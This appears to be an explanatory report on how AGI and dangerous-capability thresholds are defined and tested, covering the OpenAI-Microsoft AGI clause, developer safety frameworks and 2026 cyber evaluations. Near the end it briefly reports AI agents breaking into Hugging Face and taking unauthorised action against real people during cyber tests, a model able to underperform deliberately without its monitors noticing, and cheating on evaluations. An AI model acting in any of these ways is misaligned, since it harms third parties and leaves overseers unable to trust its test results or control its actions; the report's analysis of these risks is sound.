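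### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would help pay for its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) followed this clause through the companies' public statements.

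OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough for a mission statement but too vague for a contract, because "most" could refer to tasks, working hours or wages. If office work accounted for 60% of a country's wages but 40% of its working hours, an AI system that outperformed people only at office work would be AGI measured by wages but not by hours.

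Both companies also had a financial interest in whether OpenAI declared AGI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*, OpenAI alone could trigger the clause until October 2025. A declaration would have cut off Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI had a reason to make one early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. This suited Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it in full.

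The profit test is a poor definition of AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that nobody else sells, while several companies with equally capable general systems might compete until none of them earned much. The test was also harder to apply than it looked because, as reported, it required that the systems be able to generate the profits, not that they had already done so. Until the profits were earned and accountants could check them, someone would have to forecast them.

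In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that revenue sharing would also continue until verification.

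A panel can weigh evidence that a formula would leave out, and neither company could now decide alone whether AGI had been reached. But the panel only checked a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled when the question would come up. The same agreement limited how much compute Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before any declaration. Those limits were well above the training runs of the time. Microsoft could check before training whether it would stay within a compute limit, which it could not do with a definition of AGI.

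The panel arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

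The charter's definition still describes OpenAI's mission, but it no longer appears to affect what the two companies owe each other. OpenAI mentioned "greater predictability" but did not say it made the change because AGI is hard to define. Dates and a payment cap provide that predictability because both companies can plan around them without anyone having to judge a machine's intelligence.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

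A safety framework has to be triggered by capability rather than by a date, because its purpose is to respond to what models can do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks.

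One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The version of February 2026 described it as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling the productivity of researchers. These can differ considerably. If half of past progress came from researchers' work and half from more computing power, doubling the researchers' productivity alone would make progress only one and a half times as fast:

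0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

Anthropic has no single test for this threshold and relies partly on its own judgement. Until the policy was rewritten in February 2026, if a model crossed an earlier version of the threshold, the company had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The rewritten policy requires Anthropic to publish reports on the risks from its models every three to six months.

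OpenAI's framework has two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "High" capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability as able to create unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

- It can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
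- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI tests for these abilities with automated benchmarks and expert assessments. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches one of these levels if it helps attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause severe additional harm. The company also sets a lower alert threshold in its tests, so it has time to prepare before a model reaches the level.

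### Ruling a capability out

A test result can show that a model is clearly below a threshold, clearly above it or somewhere near it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was safe enough to release with those safeguards, and an unclear result was not enough.

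That month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that a model had passed the threshold. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

In its account of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either, because a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help someone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous.

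Such trials easily produce unclear results. Suppose 50 people attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 50 attempt it without. Eight succeed with help and five without, a difference of 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +19 points. The result is therefore consistent with the model giving no help, and also with it raising the success rate from 10% to 29%. A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer, and Anthropic says more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

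Treating an unclear result as a positive one is sensible when the safeguards are a much smaller burden than the harm they might prevent. Anthropic says ASL-3 was manageable for it. It doubts that the same will hold at higher levels, and cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible". An unclear result then has much more serious consequences, because a company that cannot meet the standard has to stop work or change its policy.

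Precaution also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear signal for other companies and governments to act, but it found that its uncertainty made for a weak public case. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and presents many of its further plans as public goals rather than firm commitments.

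The same difficulty has affected the threshold for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but called the assessment "more subjective than we would like". On 10 November the company told US investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In its safety report of 9 November for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company said that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

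These statements are compatible because one describes a model and the other describes where the company's research is heading, but they make the threshold depend partly on a forecast. This lets Anthropic prepare earlier, but it leaves outsiders with less to check because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Since April, its policy has explicitly allowed a pause even when no threshold requires one.

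### The cyber ratings of 2026

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was developing. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

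By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the training data might have contained some of the answers, the company built a replacement benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

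The rating delayed Astra but did not prevent its release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, have to catch the requests it does not refuse.

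*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, said that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The company seems to have settled many of the details only in August 2026, when people there were already using the model.

The security company Irregular also tested the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware:

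| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor but failed every Elite challenge, so someone could still argue from these results that it was not Critical. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, not all of them, but gives no number. The designers' difficulty labels are also an unreliable guide to what is hard for a model, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

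Stronger evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, it reported tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Earlier test networks had contained a weakness for models to find, but the institute deliberately planted none in this one. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

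| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They fit the part of the definition about attacks on hardened targets particularly well. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all twelve runs was not a fluke, but twelve runs are too few to measure its reliability precisely. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

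The test conditions limit what the results imply about real companies. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Without them, the test is a poor guide to what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but switching them off is right for deciding whether the model meets a capability threshold, because the threshold determines which safeguards the model needs.

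GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that letting AI agents use more compute during a test changes their measured capability. A model that fails a test may pass it with more compute. A company that wants to rule out a capability therefore has to decide how much compute an attacker might use, and test the model with that amount.

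### Fixed and relative thresholds

OpenAI's Critical level is an absolute threshold because it describes an ability without reference to other models. The EU's test for high-impact capabilities is a relative threshold, which compares one model with others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also uses a relative threshold. It counts a model as frontier if the model outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

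The forum's standard, like the EU's test, rises as models improve, so the definition can stop covering an ability that remains dangerous. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so by October 2027 it will have been available for more than a year. A new model that only equals it then will not count as frontier, because it will not outperform every model that has been available that long, but it could still meet OpenAI's Critical threshold.

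The 12-month comparison also covers models well behind the leaders. The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap holds for general ability and progress continues, such models will outperform every model from a year earlier and count as frontier too. The comparison is useful for watching every developer near the front, but too broad for picking out the few most capable models.

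The same gap suggests how quickly a dangerous ability might spread. If the gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model could match Astra's cyber skills between January and April 2027. However, AI Security Institute researchers compared models only up to February 2026, before the larger recent advances, and the institute cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will reproduce those advances.

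Anthropic has combined the two approaches. When it became hard to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold for AI research, the company promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a model with Opus 4.5 is easier than judging the pace of AI progress, because researchers can give both models the same tests. Unlike the forum's baseline, this one also stays fixed as newer models appear. But Opus 4.5 doesn't mark any particular level of danger, so the promise could eventually cover many ordinary models.

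### Who runs the tests, and when

Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger than compute thresholds are. If the small firm with the capable model had adopted OpenAI's framework, that model might well have triggered the framework's rules.

Developers spend money and time to get this accuracy. The AI Security Institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure its test network, and the Astra models solved it on their first attempt. The institute's chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer. Someone has to keep replacing capability tests as models saturate them, while a regulator can reuse a compute formula indefinitely.

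The tests also come later than a compute estimate. By the time OpenAI learned that it could not rule out Critical capability, Astra already existed and could have been stolen or misused inside the company. Anthropic's use of expected capabilities and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds reduce this problem, but both depend on predicting how fast models will improve.

Unlike counting arithmetic operations, testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a cyber test at the time. The AI Security Institute disclosed a similar incident, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

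Capability tests also depend on the model trying to do well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. The evidence comes largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and the company found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of safety when evaluators may miss deliberate underperformance. Cheating can also inflate scores, and the AI Security Institute found it in all its cyber evaluations.

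Developers also judge their own models. OpenAI chooses the tests, interprets words such as "many" and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it loses money from any delay. Its Critical ratings are some evidence against simple self-interest, since they brought it extra costs and restrictions, though a reputation for powerful models may also attract customers. Outside testing helps, but it does not always come in time to affect a release. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November and published the results about two weeks after the launch. It published its results for GPT-6 Astra on the same network three months after that model's release.

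Companies can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes corrected unclear wording, which a law might have kept for years. But a company under commercial pressure could also relax a threshold as its models approach it.

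California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company still writes its own capability thresholds.
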